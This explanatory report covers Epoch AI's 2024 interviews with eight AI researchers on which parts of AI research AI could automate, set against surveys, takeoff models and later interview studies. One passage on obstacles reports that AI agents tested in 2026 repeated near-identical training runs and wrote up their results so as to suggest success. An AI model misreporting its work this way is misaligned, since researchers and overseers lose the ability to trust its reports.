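# Epoch AI's 2024 interviews with AI researchers on automating AI research

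## What did Epoch AI want to learn, and how did it run the interviews?

For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in artificial intelligence, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Owen asked what their work consists of, which parts AI could take over within five years, and whether AI that passed certain tests would speed up their work.

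AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of producing better AI systems, from choosing ideas to writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Forecasters pay it special attention because its progress could feed on itself. Unlike a fruit-picking robot, which doesn't help design the next one, an AI system that writes and runs AI experiments could help produce a better AI system, which would in turn be better at writing and running experiments. The idea dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing described thinking machines that would converse "to sharpen their wits", a 

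passage Owen quotes.

Nobody knows how strong this feedback would be. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in October 2023 about a version of the argument, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research and development. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reasons for doubt, including that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

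The question has become more pressing since Owen's interviews. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. That November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecast for the arrival of AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They moved it to 2027 after METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic.

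### The evidence available in 2024

Owen started from the point in labor economics that automation happens task by task and rarely replaces a whole job at once. A task can be fully automated, meaning AI does it in place of a person, or partially automated, meaning AI helps a person do it faster or better. Economists also include deskilling, where the technology lets a less skilled person do the task.

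One way to predict automation is to break occupations into tasks and rate each task on features such as the skills it needs and how well machines handle them. A variant matches descriptions of tasks to descriptions of inventions, for example in patents. By Owen's reading, such methods explain perhaps 1 to 10% of the changes in hiring and wages in past waves of automation. They also rate occupations without estimating dates or hours, whereas Owen wanted to answer more specific questions, such as when AI could do half of the researcher-hours that go into a frontier language model.

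Surveys can get dates from the people who know the work best. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was, to their knowledge, the largest of AI researchers up to then, with 2,778 respondents who had published at one of six leading venues. Its answers are now dated, but they show the difficulty Owen faced. Individual predictions ranged from years to centuries. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. For every *occupation*, the corresponding year was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap of about 70 years. Question order may explain part of it, since the occupation question came after a series of questions about particular jobs.

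A subtler change of wording also affected the forecasts. The researchers asked half of the respondents in how many years a milestone would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half how likely it was to be feasible by a given year. For machines that outperform people at every task, the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years with the first wording and 34 years with the second.

The forecasts for AI research had this problem too. "AI researcher" was one of the occupations in the survey, and the pooled answers put its full automation later than the date for machines doing every task, even though those tasks include an AI researcher's. Owen cites the survey for the finding that over half of researchers saw at least a 50% chance of AI doing all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, but acknowledges in a footnote that the figure comes from the question about every task and that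 other phrasings gave different results.

The response rate was 15%, and in a check of random samples, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among those who did not respond. This is a problem for a question about frontier AI, because companies build much of it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They write that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that large framing effects suggest any single answer may be inaccurate.

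Newer surveys have not fixed the problem. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large survey of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute has since published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a panel polled in April and May 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, and the range was still wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The difference between 2050 and the 2023 survey's 2047 is not a sign that researchers have grown more cautious, because the newer panel includes economists and policy researchers and its definition covers only non-physical work.

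An earlier round of the same panel, in November and December 2025, covered a topic closer to Owen's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

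In the shorter *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen writes that one purpose of the interviews was to see where researchers disagree and why. A forecast date, even an accurate one, doesn't include the reasoning behind it. Two people who answer 2035 and 2090 may disagree about how fast AI will learn to code, about whether coding is what holds research back, or only about what the question means.

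### Eight people, one hour each

The study had three goals. Owen wanted a detailed description of the tasks in AI research, to see where automation would be easiest and where it would matter most. He wanted predictions with reasons, preferably in a form that later work could test. He also wanted researchers' opinions of evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, here usually by giving it a sample task from AI research. Several groups had begun to build such tests, but Owen thought they were doing so piecemeal, by picking tasks that seemed intuitively relevant.

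The interviews were funded by the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that wanted more evidence on AI's contribution to AI research. The institute was one of the organizations working on evaluations, which fits the third goal.

Participants needed publications at a leading conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, or similar experience. Owen looked for people who had improved the architecture or algorithms of AI models, enhanced models after their main training, or helped develop large models. He found candidates through recent papers, existing professional connections, or referrals from people he had found in those ways, and invited them directly.

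Three of the eight researchers worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Four had experience with large language models at frontier labs or on leading open-source models. Three of them mainly trained models, and the fourth evaluated them. The other four researched post-training enhancements, architectures and algorithms, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Two of the eight described their jobs as mostly management.

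The interviews were semi-structured: the interviewer had a fixed list of open questions and room for follow-ups. Owen printed the script with its timings.

| Part of the interview | Minutes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 5 | Context, structure and terminology |
| The participant's work | 10–20 | A typical day, then the key tasks in more detail |
| Predictions | 10–20 | Which tasks AI could or could not automate in five years, why, and with what effect |
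| Two sample evaluations | 20–40 | Time that AI could save on such tasks, how realistic each test is, and its limitations |
| Evaluations in general | 5–20 | Other tasks worth testing, and other ways to detect AI speeding up research |

The upper limits add up to 105 minutes, so no one-hour interview could have reached all of them. The two sample evaluations got the largest block, at least a third of the hour.

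Both were tests for AI agents, systems that carry out a multi-step task by themselves using tools such as a code editor. In the first, the agent receives a language model's code and its weights, the numbers set during training. It has to replace the model's attention mechanism with sparse attention, train the altered model a little further, and measure how well it performs. Attention relates each piece of a text to the other pieces, and the computing it requires grows steeply as texts get longer. Sparse attention requires less because it relates each piece to only some of the others. The task represents a common kind of work, in which one person builds, runs and reports on an experiment that someone else has already specified.

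In the second test, the agent has to find and fix a timing error between CUDA streams in machine-learning code. CUDA is Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips, and a CUDA stream is a queue of operations. Several streams can run at the same time. If one reads data before another has finished writing it, the program may give wrong results, sometimes only on some runs, which makes the error hard to reproduce.

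Owen chose these two from evaluations then under development because they resembled real research more closely than, say, the data-science competitions on the website Kaggle that many tests used. Owen also chose them because they were too hard for the AI systems of 2024 but easier than an unsolved research problem. Both are engineering tasks, the study's term for writing, optimizing and debugging code for experiments. They require little research judgment, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and interpreting results.

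Owen analyzed the answers using thematic analysis, which means labeling passages of interview text and grouping the labels into recurring themes. He first looked for themes in the answers to each question and labeled them participant by participant. In later passes he included the follow-up questions. He reports the results as summary statements with counts, such as "six participants mostly expected" a particular outcome, and illustrates them with lightly edited quotations. Owen doesn't mention anyone else labeling the interviews independently, so the counts depend on one reading of what people meant.

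### How much eight people can tell

Those counts are too small to give reliable percentages for the field. Suppose six of eight participants agree on something. Even if the eight were a random sample of AI researchers, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 35% to 97%, so a minority of the field could hold that view, or nearly everyone could. Estimating a share near 75% to within ten percentage points either way would take a random sample of roughly 70 people.

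Eight interviews are much better for finding the common reasons behind researchers' views than for measuring how common those reasons are. If a quarter of all researchers have a particular reason for doubting that AI will automate their work, there is about a 90% chance (1 − 0.75⁸) that at least one of eight randomly chosen researchers has it. For a reason held by one researcher in ten, the chance is 57%. With 25 interviewees, the number in the later *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), it would be 93%.

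The 90% figure is somewhat high because it assumes that people voice every reason they have. If they mention a given reason only half the time in a one-hour conversation, the chance of hearing one held by a quarter of researchers drops to 66%. Hearing every reason is also less likely than hearing any one of them. With five independent reasons, each held by a quarter of the field and always voiced, the chance of hearing all five from eight people is about 59%.

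Because the questions were open-ended, the number of participants who raised an issue is best read as a minimum for how many considered it one, not as a vote. When four participants bring up a problem, the other four may disagree, agree but have run out of time, or never have thought of it.

The sample was not random. Owen recruited partly through professional contacts and referrals and does not say how many of the eight participants came by each route. People within reach of a forecasting group may have thought about automation more than their colleagues have. Any participants who knew one another may also have influenced each other's opinions, which would leave fewer than eight independent views. Including a variety of employers reduces this risk, but it also means that the study's findings about large industry labs rest on three people.

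The interviewer's choice of sample tasks is another limit. A participant who spends half an hour on sparse attention and a CUDA bug will have more to say about engineering than about inventing research ideas. Participants made their five-year predictions before they saw the tests, so the tasks are less likely to have influenced those predictions than their judgments of how much an AI that passed the tests would help.

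Owen also asked people how much of their working time AI could save if it could do tasks like these, and some answered with a percentage. He calls the estimates "approximate and speculative" and suggests that a follow-up study measure how researchers spend their time, for instance by recording their screens. That would improve the estimate of hours saved but wouldn't settle how much faster research would go, because even if AI did these tasks, a project could still have to wait for computing power to run its experiments.

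## Which parts of AI research did the researchers expect to be automated?

All eight participants expected AI to automate mainly engineering over the next five years, and much less of the work of choosing ideas or interpreting results. They disagreed about how soon AI would take over engineering tasks and how much that would help.

### The research loop

Owen describes AI research as a loop. A researcher creates a hypothesis, designs an experiment to test it, runs the experiment and analyzes the results, which lead to new hypotheses. Designing an experiment includes writing the code, so that stage contains most of the engineering. Owen split the four stages into eight tasks and judged each to be easier to automate, harder to automate or unclear from the interviews. The examples below come from the participants, whom Owen identifies only as P1 to P8.

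| Stage | Task | Example | Owen's verdict on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | P1 looks for an important problem with room for progress | Harder: requires deep reasoning and new ideas |
| | Detailed planning | P4 plans an experiment whose two possible outcomes would favor different hypotheses | Unclear: participants disagreed about how formulaic this is |
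| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | P8 reproduces a large model's odd behavior in a very simple example | Easier: coding assistants will probably keep improving |
| | Performance engineering | P8 times a working program, finds the slow part and reworks the algorithm | Unclear: opinions differed on AI's reasoning and reliability |
| | Debugging | P5 tests a failing setup on one machine, then adds complications one by one | Easier: people can check fixes more easily, and even simple fixes help |
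| Running experiments | Organizing distributed training (training spread over many chips) | P4 keeps a spreadsheet of planned experiments and their timetable | Unclear: AI's training data lacks many of the details |
| | Monitoring training runs | P5 makes sure that faults in the computing cluster don't kill experiments | Easier: often repetitive, though it may require high reliability |
| Analyzing results | Analyzing results | P2 sees that a model gets half of a subtask right and traces most of the errors to one behavior | Harder: requires deep reasoning in new situations, and high reliability |

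The verdicts are Owen's own synthesis, and he doesn't report how many participants would have agreed with each one. Some rest on more testimony than others. Every participant talked about engineering, but only two distinguished organizing experiments from monitoring them. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task.

Smaller versions of the research loop also occur within its steps. A researcher who is coding a new architecture may run into a bug, guess at the cause and design a small experiment to test that guess. So debugging, which Owen rates as easier to automate, can include some of the hypothesis-making that he rates as harder.

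Participants also described two activities outside the research loop, and Owen did not assess whether either would be automated. Seven participants mentioned studying other people's work, usually in a literature review early in a project. Six stressed communication, mostly informal conversations with collaborators.

A list of eight tasks is coarse compared with the one in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is named after a database of US occupations and has more than sixty. Its compilers split a task whenever they thought AI would take over its parts at very different times. They rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. Differences between tasks can be large. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that coding agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished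 models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Six of Owen's participants emphasized the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses. P3 described the choice of topic as "such high leverage", because a project on an unimportant topic is likely to stay unimportant. Yet participants described this work as quick compared with carrying out the idea. Owen couldn't estimate how many hours it takes, since planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments.

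All eight researchers described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. P3 expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Senior researchers did less of this work themselves, but P6 said that people in AI who aren't doing engineering are almost always managing people who are. AI that took over engineering could therefore free much of researchers' time, but a project's value would still depend on someone's choice of what to work on.

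### Five-year predictions

Owen sorted the predictions into three groups. Most participants stressed that they had little confidence in their answers and were describing only the scenario they thought most likely.

Two participants were extremely optimistic. They expected that within five years researchers would describe an experiment in ordinary language, and an agent would write the code and run it. Based on how the two later said they spend their time, this could automate half or more of their current work. P7 imagined a model that would manage the code and the experiments, and perhaps the next training run.

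Four researchers were somewhat optimistic. They thought AI assistants would keep improving and help with AI research, but fully automate few tasks. They typically expected a better version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, or a tool that checks code for common mistakes. P4 thought even this could matter, since coding takes up so much of people's time.

The remaining two were pessimistic and expected assistants to help with easier software engineering but to have only a modest effect on research. P1 thought predicting the next piece of text, which is how language models learn, was a long way from finding a simple truth in messy data. Owen doesn't name the other pessimist, but his counts of who doubted the sample tests suggest it was P8.

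P1 thought AI that works alongside a researcher could bring an improvement of 20 to 50% at most, and called even that "pretty optimistic". AI that replaced a researcher's labor might cause a sudden and substantial acceleration, P1 thought. An assistant still needs someone to work with it, so the number of researchers and their working hours limit the gain, whereas a company could run as many copies of a replacement as its computers allowed. P1 was pessimistic about AI reaching that point soon.

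### What stood in the way

Participants named five weaknesses of the AI systems of 2024. Four people mentioned reliability, and two of them expected it to improve substantially within five years. Someone has to check an unreliable agent's work, which may take as much time as the agent saved. P5 imagined an agent trying a method from a paper and reporting that it didn't work. The researcher wouldn't know whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake. P2 had a similar problem with existing tools, whose code contained errors that took time to debug. P2 also said that a human engineer could explain the code, while AI's explanations were weaker and less connected to the code's purpose.

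Researchers still had the burden of checking every result two years later, when Owen and Bye (2026) tested newer agents on a research project in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which could make a useless method look better by chance, and their write-ups gave a misleading impression of success.

Open-ended planning also came up in four interviews, and again two people expected substantial improvement. P6 gave the example of being asked to raise a model's score from 75% to 80%, with no hint how. P6 thought such tasks would become much more common and be harder to automate.

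Three participants mentioned reasoning over long contexts, and one of them expected a big improvement. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Companies were advertising windows of millions of tokens (short pieces of text), big enough for an entire code repository. P2 objected that a model may be able to take in that much text without being able to use it.

Two participants brought up deep reasoning, and neither expected it to improve substantially. P1 gave the example of designing CUDA code, where the programmer must find an abstraction that covers most of what deep learning requires and suits the chip. P1 thought the reasoning of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, was too shallow for this.

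Two participants raised a fifth weakness, novelty, and again neither expected substantial improvement. P6 pointed out that frontier research includes problems nobody has solved before, such as how to run things at extremely large scales. Even familiar work may be missing from a model's training data if people rarely write it down. P5 spent much time on problems in large computing clusters that a research paper would leave out, and P1 described working out the hidden design of a chip to write faster code for it.

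Some participants expected big gains in reliability, planning and the use of long contexts, but nobody expected them in deep reasoning or novelty. Creating hypotheses and analyzing results depend heavily on those two abilities, so this fits the shared view that engineering would be automated first. However, only two people raised deep reasoning as an obstacle, and only two raised novelty.

Participants also saw practical limits that could remain after AI became capable enough to automate research. Three thought that agents might need too much computing power, especially if they ran their own experiments, and that laboratories might prefer to use spare capacity for experiments and scaling up models. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers considered a hypothetical company with 900 times its usual research labor, all of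 it AI, and enough extra computing power to run it. Most still named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. Computing power could therefore limit both the number of agents and the experiments they could try.

Two of Owen's participants thought researchers need to know their own code. P8 argued that you see every decision in a new kind of experiment when you write it yourself, and that you need to keep track of those decisions to debug it later. On this view, a researcher who hands the coding to an agent loses some of the understanding needed to interpret the results and find the next hypothesis. Even a perfectly reliable agent wouldn't solve that problem unless it also took over the interpretation.

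### How much would engineering agents help?

Owen asked participants what would change if agents could do the kinds of work that his two sample tests covered. Five of the eight thought an agent that could implement and run well-defined experiments would significantly accelerate AI research. Six thought the same of an agent that could debug.

Researchers gave very different estimates of how much time an agent for well-defined experiments would save. P4 said it would automate "60% of my time", while P8 expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Much of the gap is explained by their jobs. P4 had spent at least a month implementing and testing versions of sparse attention, which is almost exactly what the sample test required. P8 considered that coding fairly simple. Both estimates may be right for the researcher's own work, so an average would not accurately describe either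 job.

P7 noted that "well-defined" could mean either that the agent had seen similar examples in training or that it had received the documentation a human researcher would get. An agent that could handle only the first kind of task would be less useful, since examples of truly new research are unlikely to be in its training data.

Automating debugging had more support, but participants were reluctant to say how much time it would save. The exception was P3, who estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Six participants stressed that bugs vary greatly in difficulty, and three said that explicit errors might be easier to fix than unwanted behavior with no error message. P8 said AI would be "infinitely more useful" if it could find mistakes in code that runs without errors but produces mathematically wrong results. Three others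 thought that help with fairly easy bugs alone could be significant. One of them, P5, would have welcomed suggested next steps and patches for simple errors.

The two participants who were pessimistic about the next five years also doubted that agents able to pass the sample tests would speed up research much. Owen concludes that they may have expected AI to improve about as much as the other participants did, but thought the improvement would be less useful.

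Owen writes in his web summary that "essentially, all participants" expected the automation of engineering to accelerate AI research substantially, and that they differed over how capable the AI would have to be. In the full report, however, he calls P8 "particularly skeptical" that research could benefit from automating implementation. The two accounts are partly compatible, because P8 did want help with the hardest bugs, but P8's argument for writing your own code applies however capable the AI is. The counts in the full report support the narrower conclusion that all eight participants expected engineering to be automated first, and that six expected agents that could do at least one of the two kinds of work to make a substantial difference.

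Researchers interviewed a year later expected a similar order. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report that 17 of their 25 participants described AI first getting better at programming and then becoming more autonomous. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many.

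### Suggestions for better evaluations

When Owen asked how they would detect AI speeding up research, five participants suggested measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI tools, instead of testing agents on their own. Participants' preferences largely matched their predictions. The two extreme optimists wanted tests of agents, the two pessimists argued most strongly for studying productivity, and the others saw benefits in both. If AI helps mainly through assistants, research could speed up without any agent passing a test. Tests of agents are better suited to detecting the sudden change P1 described, in which AI replaces labor. Owen suggests using both methods.

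AI's effect on productivity has proved hard to measure. In February, METR (2026) reported on an experiment in which software developers listed tasks they planned to do and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were leaving some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most.

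Asking people directly has other problems. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value when people use AI for less important work that would once have taken too long, such as building an interactive dashboard. METR warns that even the value estimates may be too high.

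The most common request for tests of agents, made by four participants, was more variation within each type of task. An agent might do well on a single test because the test happened to resemble something in its training data. Three participants suggested using real bugs, although a model may already have seen the published solutions. To avoid this, P7 suggested finding an obscure bug on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help, and inventing a similar one. Two participants wanted tests to examine reliability, for instance by comparing an agent's average performance with its best.

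P5 proposed dividing a task like the sparse-attention test into perhaps 15 steps and grading each separately, so that an agent could get credit for choosing good settings even if it had failed to write the code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) does something similar. It divides the replication of 20 AI papers into 8,316 requirements that an agent either meets or doesn't, and an agent can earn credit for correct code without reproducing the paper's result. Each paper's list of requirements took several weeks to prepare, with help from one of the paper's authors.

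Participants also wanted tests of other tasks. Three prioritized time-consuming work that might be fairly easy to automate, such as "babysitting training runs" (P1). P5 noted that neither sample test covered creating and curating datasets, and P8 recommended tracking researchers' time first to find out which tasks matter. Two participants asked for harder problems that might hold research back after AI had taken over the easier work. P6 suggested improving a system's performance when nothing is obviously wrong with it, and P7 suggested using small experiments to predict how a method will behave at large scale. Owen and Bye built a similarly open-ended test in 2026. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, and had to do everything from finding the idea to analyzing the results.

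## What can interviews add to surveys and to models of AI progress?

Surveys show how widely opinions vary, and models show what follows from a set of assumptions. Interviews give the reasons behind opinions. They can also produce lists of the tasks that make up a job, and assumptions for modelers to try.

Surveys can also collect explanations. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys and together wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). An interviewer's main advantage over such a panel is being able to ask follow-up questions. When P7 pointed out that a "well-defined" experiment could mean two things, Owen could record what P7 thought of each. A survey respondent might have picked one meaning without saying which.

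Modelers can also get assumptions directly from surveys. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. They then asked how likely it was that AI progress would become more than three times faster. Modelers can use such a probability, but they can't learn from it what would hold progress back.

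### What a takeoff model takes as inputs

A takeoff model estimates how fast AI would progress once AI does part or all of AI research. In the AI Futures Model of December 2025, research depends on coding labor, experiment compute and research judgment. People and AI supply the coding labor, which prepares experiments, and the compute runs them. The model combines coding labor and compute into a rate of experimentation and multiplies it by research judgment, so a company with twice the judgment learns as much from half as many experiments.

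This research makes AI software more efficient, so the same computing power produces a better AI system. The better system does more of the coding and has better research judgment, which speeds up the next round of research. But each gain in efficiency takes more research than the last, and a shortage of compute for experiments can hold back even a company with plenty of labor.

How much it holds the company back depends on how well extra labor can make up for missing compute. The model combines labor L and compute C, after adjusting both for diminishing returns, with the formula

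(αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on compute and ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative, there is a ceiling on what unlimited labor can achieve with fixed compute. With equal weights, the ceiling is almost 90 times the original rate at the model's central estimate of ρ = −0.155, but less than 6 times at ρ = −0.4, a value that economists have estimated for labor and capital in US manufacturing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate for AI research.

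Few of the model's inputs came from asking researchers. Its forecast of AI's coding ability starts from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete. There is no comparable measurement for research judgment. The modelers assumed that one researcher in a thousand has judgment at least 3.7 times as good as the median researcher's, and a survey with 12 answers gave some support to the shape of that distribution. They based their estimate of how fast AI's judgment would improve on how quickly AI had passed through the human range at other skills. They acknowledge that only some of the model's values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

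An earlier model by some of the same people relied more on researchers' answers. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times for research judgment alone.

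Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect of AI that is far better than any human researcher by squaring their friends' figure of 3.25, which gives about 10. Squaring magnifies any error in the friends' answers. An answer of 2 would have given 4, and an answer of 5 would have given 25.

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast their work would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 60% of its current speed. They lowered this to 40% for frontier companies, whose research needs more compute, and concluded that making every researcher 30 times faster would make progress about 7 times faster. With the original 60%, the same kind of extrapolation gives about 14 times.

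### From hours saved to faster research

Owen's interviews didn't ask for inputs like these, and Owen left open how automating tasks would affect the speed of whole projects. Some of the answers can still serve as inputs to a simple calculation. If a share s of the work becomes g times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

times faster. P4 thought an agent for well-defined experiments would automate 60% of P4's time. If those tasks then took no time at all, P4 would work 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. If they went five times faster, perhaps because P4 still had to write instructions and check the results, the answer would be 1/(0.4 + 0.12), or 1.9 times.

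P8 expected the same agent to save only hours or days over several months. For example, saving three days out of 60 would make P8 only 1.05 times as fast.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, P4 might respond to cheap coding by running many more experiments. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) uses a more general formula for researchers who can shift their time:

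(s × g^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 the researcher needs both kinds in fixed proportions, and the general formula gives the same result as the simpler one. At σ = 1 the general formula becomes g^s. The table applies it to the two participants, assuming the agent makes its share of the work five times faster.

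| Elasticity σ | P4's speed-up (60% of work) | P8's speed-up (5% of work) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.20 |

P4's result depends a lot on σ, so an interviewer could help modelers by asking participants what they would do with the time they saved.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also object that the simple formula counts only time. Suppose coding and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all. Research could still go more than twice as fast if AI chose much better experiments.

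AI progress depends on compute as well as labor, so even a correct figure for labor doesn't give the speedup in progress. Kwa quotes a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If compute stayed fixed and everyone's work were like P4's, the agent could multiply labor by 2.5 and speed up progress by about 65%, since 2.5^0.55 is about 1.65. P4's more cautious labor figure of 1.9 gives a speedup of about 40%. If everyone's work were like P8's, with a labor figure of 1.05, the speedup would be about 3%.

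Doubling the pace under Greenblatt's rule would take about 3.5 times the labor. To reach that under the simple formula, AI would have to take over roughly 72% of all research work and do it instantly.

### Five researchers and 900 times the labor

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a much larger change. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a human, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. Forethought summarized their answers as suggesting that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, with compute for experiments as the main bottleneck. The individual answers varied more widely than that.

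| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times over the next 3 years' worth of progress, 2 to 2.5 over 10 years' worth, 3 over 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times over 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times over 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 over 10 |
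| 5 | No estimate | 3 times over 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 over 10 |

Researchers 1 and 5 expected a greater speed-up over longer periods, while Researcher 4 expected a smaller one. Forethought reports reasons for both views but doesn't say who gave them. One interviewee thought that after the easy improvements, better algorithms would bring diminishing returns unless compute also grew. Another expected a breakthrough like the transformer (the design behind today's language models) to open up new research for the extra labor to do.

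The interviewees also explained why compute would limit some kinds of research more than others. Small experiments mainly require coding time, so abundant labor would allow many more of them. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that ran only small experiments might have abandoned it.

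They also disagreed about research judgment. One researcher's instinct was that choosing experiments almost perfectly wouldn't be much better than what competent researchers already do. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI could eventually become at least 1,000 times better than the best humans just by choosing better experiments. The results of a takeoff model depend heavily on who is right.

Forethought recruited the five through its professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Their estimates were also inconsistent. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each person's estimates for separate improvements, such as having no bugs or choosing better experiments. The geometric mean of the results was 14 times, compared with about 5 times for the direct answers. They attribute the gap to great uncertainty and the short time people had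 to think. The questions may also explain some of it, since most of the separate estimates covered only the experimental part of a project.

These answers nevertheless influenced the 2025 model. Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of possible speed-ups implied that many fast copies of an AI matching the best human researchers would make software progress 417 times faster, which they thought was too high. They took the typical interview answer of 5 and doubled it, because about half of AI progress had come from more training compute and they were counting only software. They then multiplied by 2.5, because every AI researcher would be as good as the company's best, and got roughly 25. Another estimate, which used their poll and survey, was 26, and they settled on 25.

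We can also work backwards from the interviews to a rule like Greenblatt's. If 900 times the labor makes progress 2 to 20 times faster, the pace is proportional to labor raised to a power between 0.10 and 0.44. But 30 people rarely get 30 times as much done as one. If the 30 copies count only as the square root of 30, or about 5.5 workers, labor increases 164-fold and the power is between 0.14 and 0.59. Greenblatt's 0.55 is near the top of that second range. This is only an illustration, since the interviewees gave no such powers and the true power may not be constant.

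The lowest value looks implausible if it also applies to cuts in labor. With a power of 0.10, a company that kept only 1/900 of its labor would still progress half as fast as before. Greenblatt and Lifland make a similar comparison in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They argue that if you'd expect a company with far fewer researchers and much less time, but the same total compute, to make much less progress, you should expect a company with a huge number of automated researchers to make much more. This is a good reason to doubt a very low constant power, but a weaker reason to doubt a compute ceiling, because near a ceiling extra labor adds little even though losing most of the labor would slow progress drastically.

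### Twenty-five more interviews

Field and colleagues interviewed a larger group in August and September 2025, so their results can be used to check whether Owen's themes reappeared. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

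Fifteen participants distinguished between ideas and execution, which matches Owen's findings. Eleven named compute as a possible limit on automating AI research and five named data, while three of Owen's eight participants named compute. The similar shares for compute mean little because the questions differed, but compute came up as a possible limit in all three sets of interviews. Some participants in the 2025 study thought that companies could overcome this limit by building more computing capacity, while others thought it might prevent explosive growth altogether.

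The larger study also found a divide between researchers at frontier companies and academics, which Owen could hardly have detected with three people from large industry labs. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, although one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. Of the 21 participants who gave a clear answer, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, according to the newsletter The Attack Surface.

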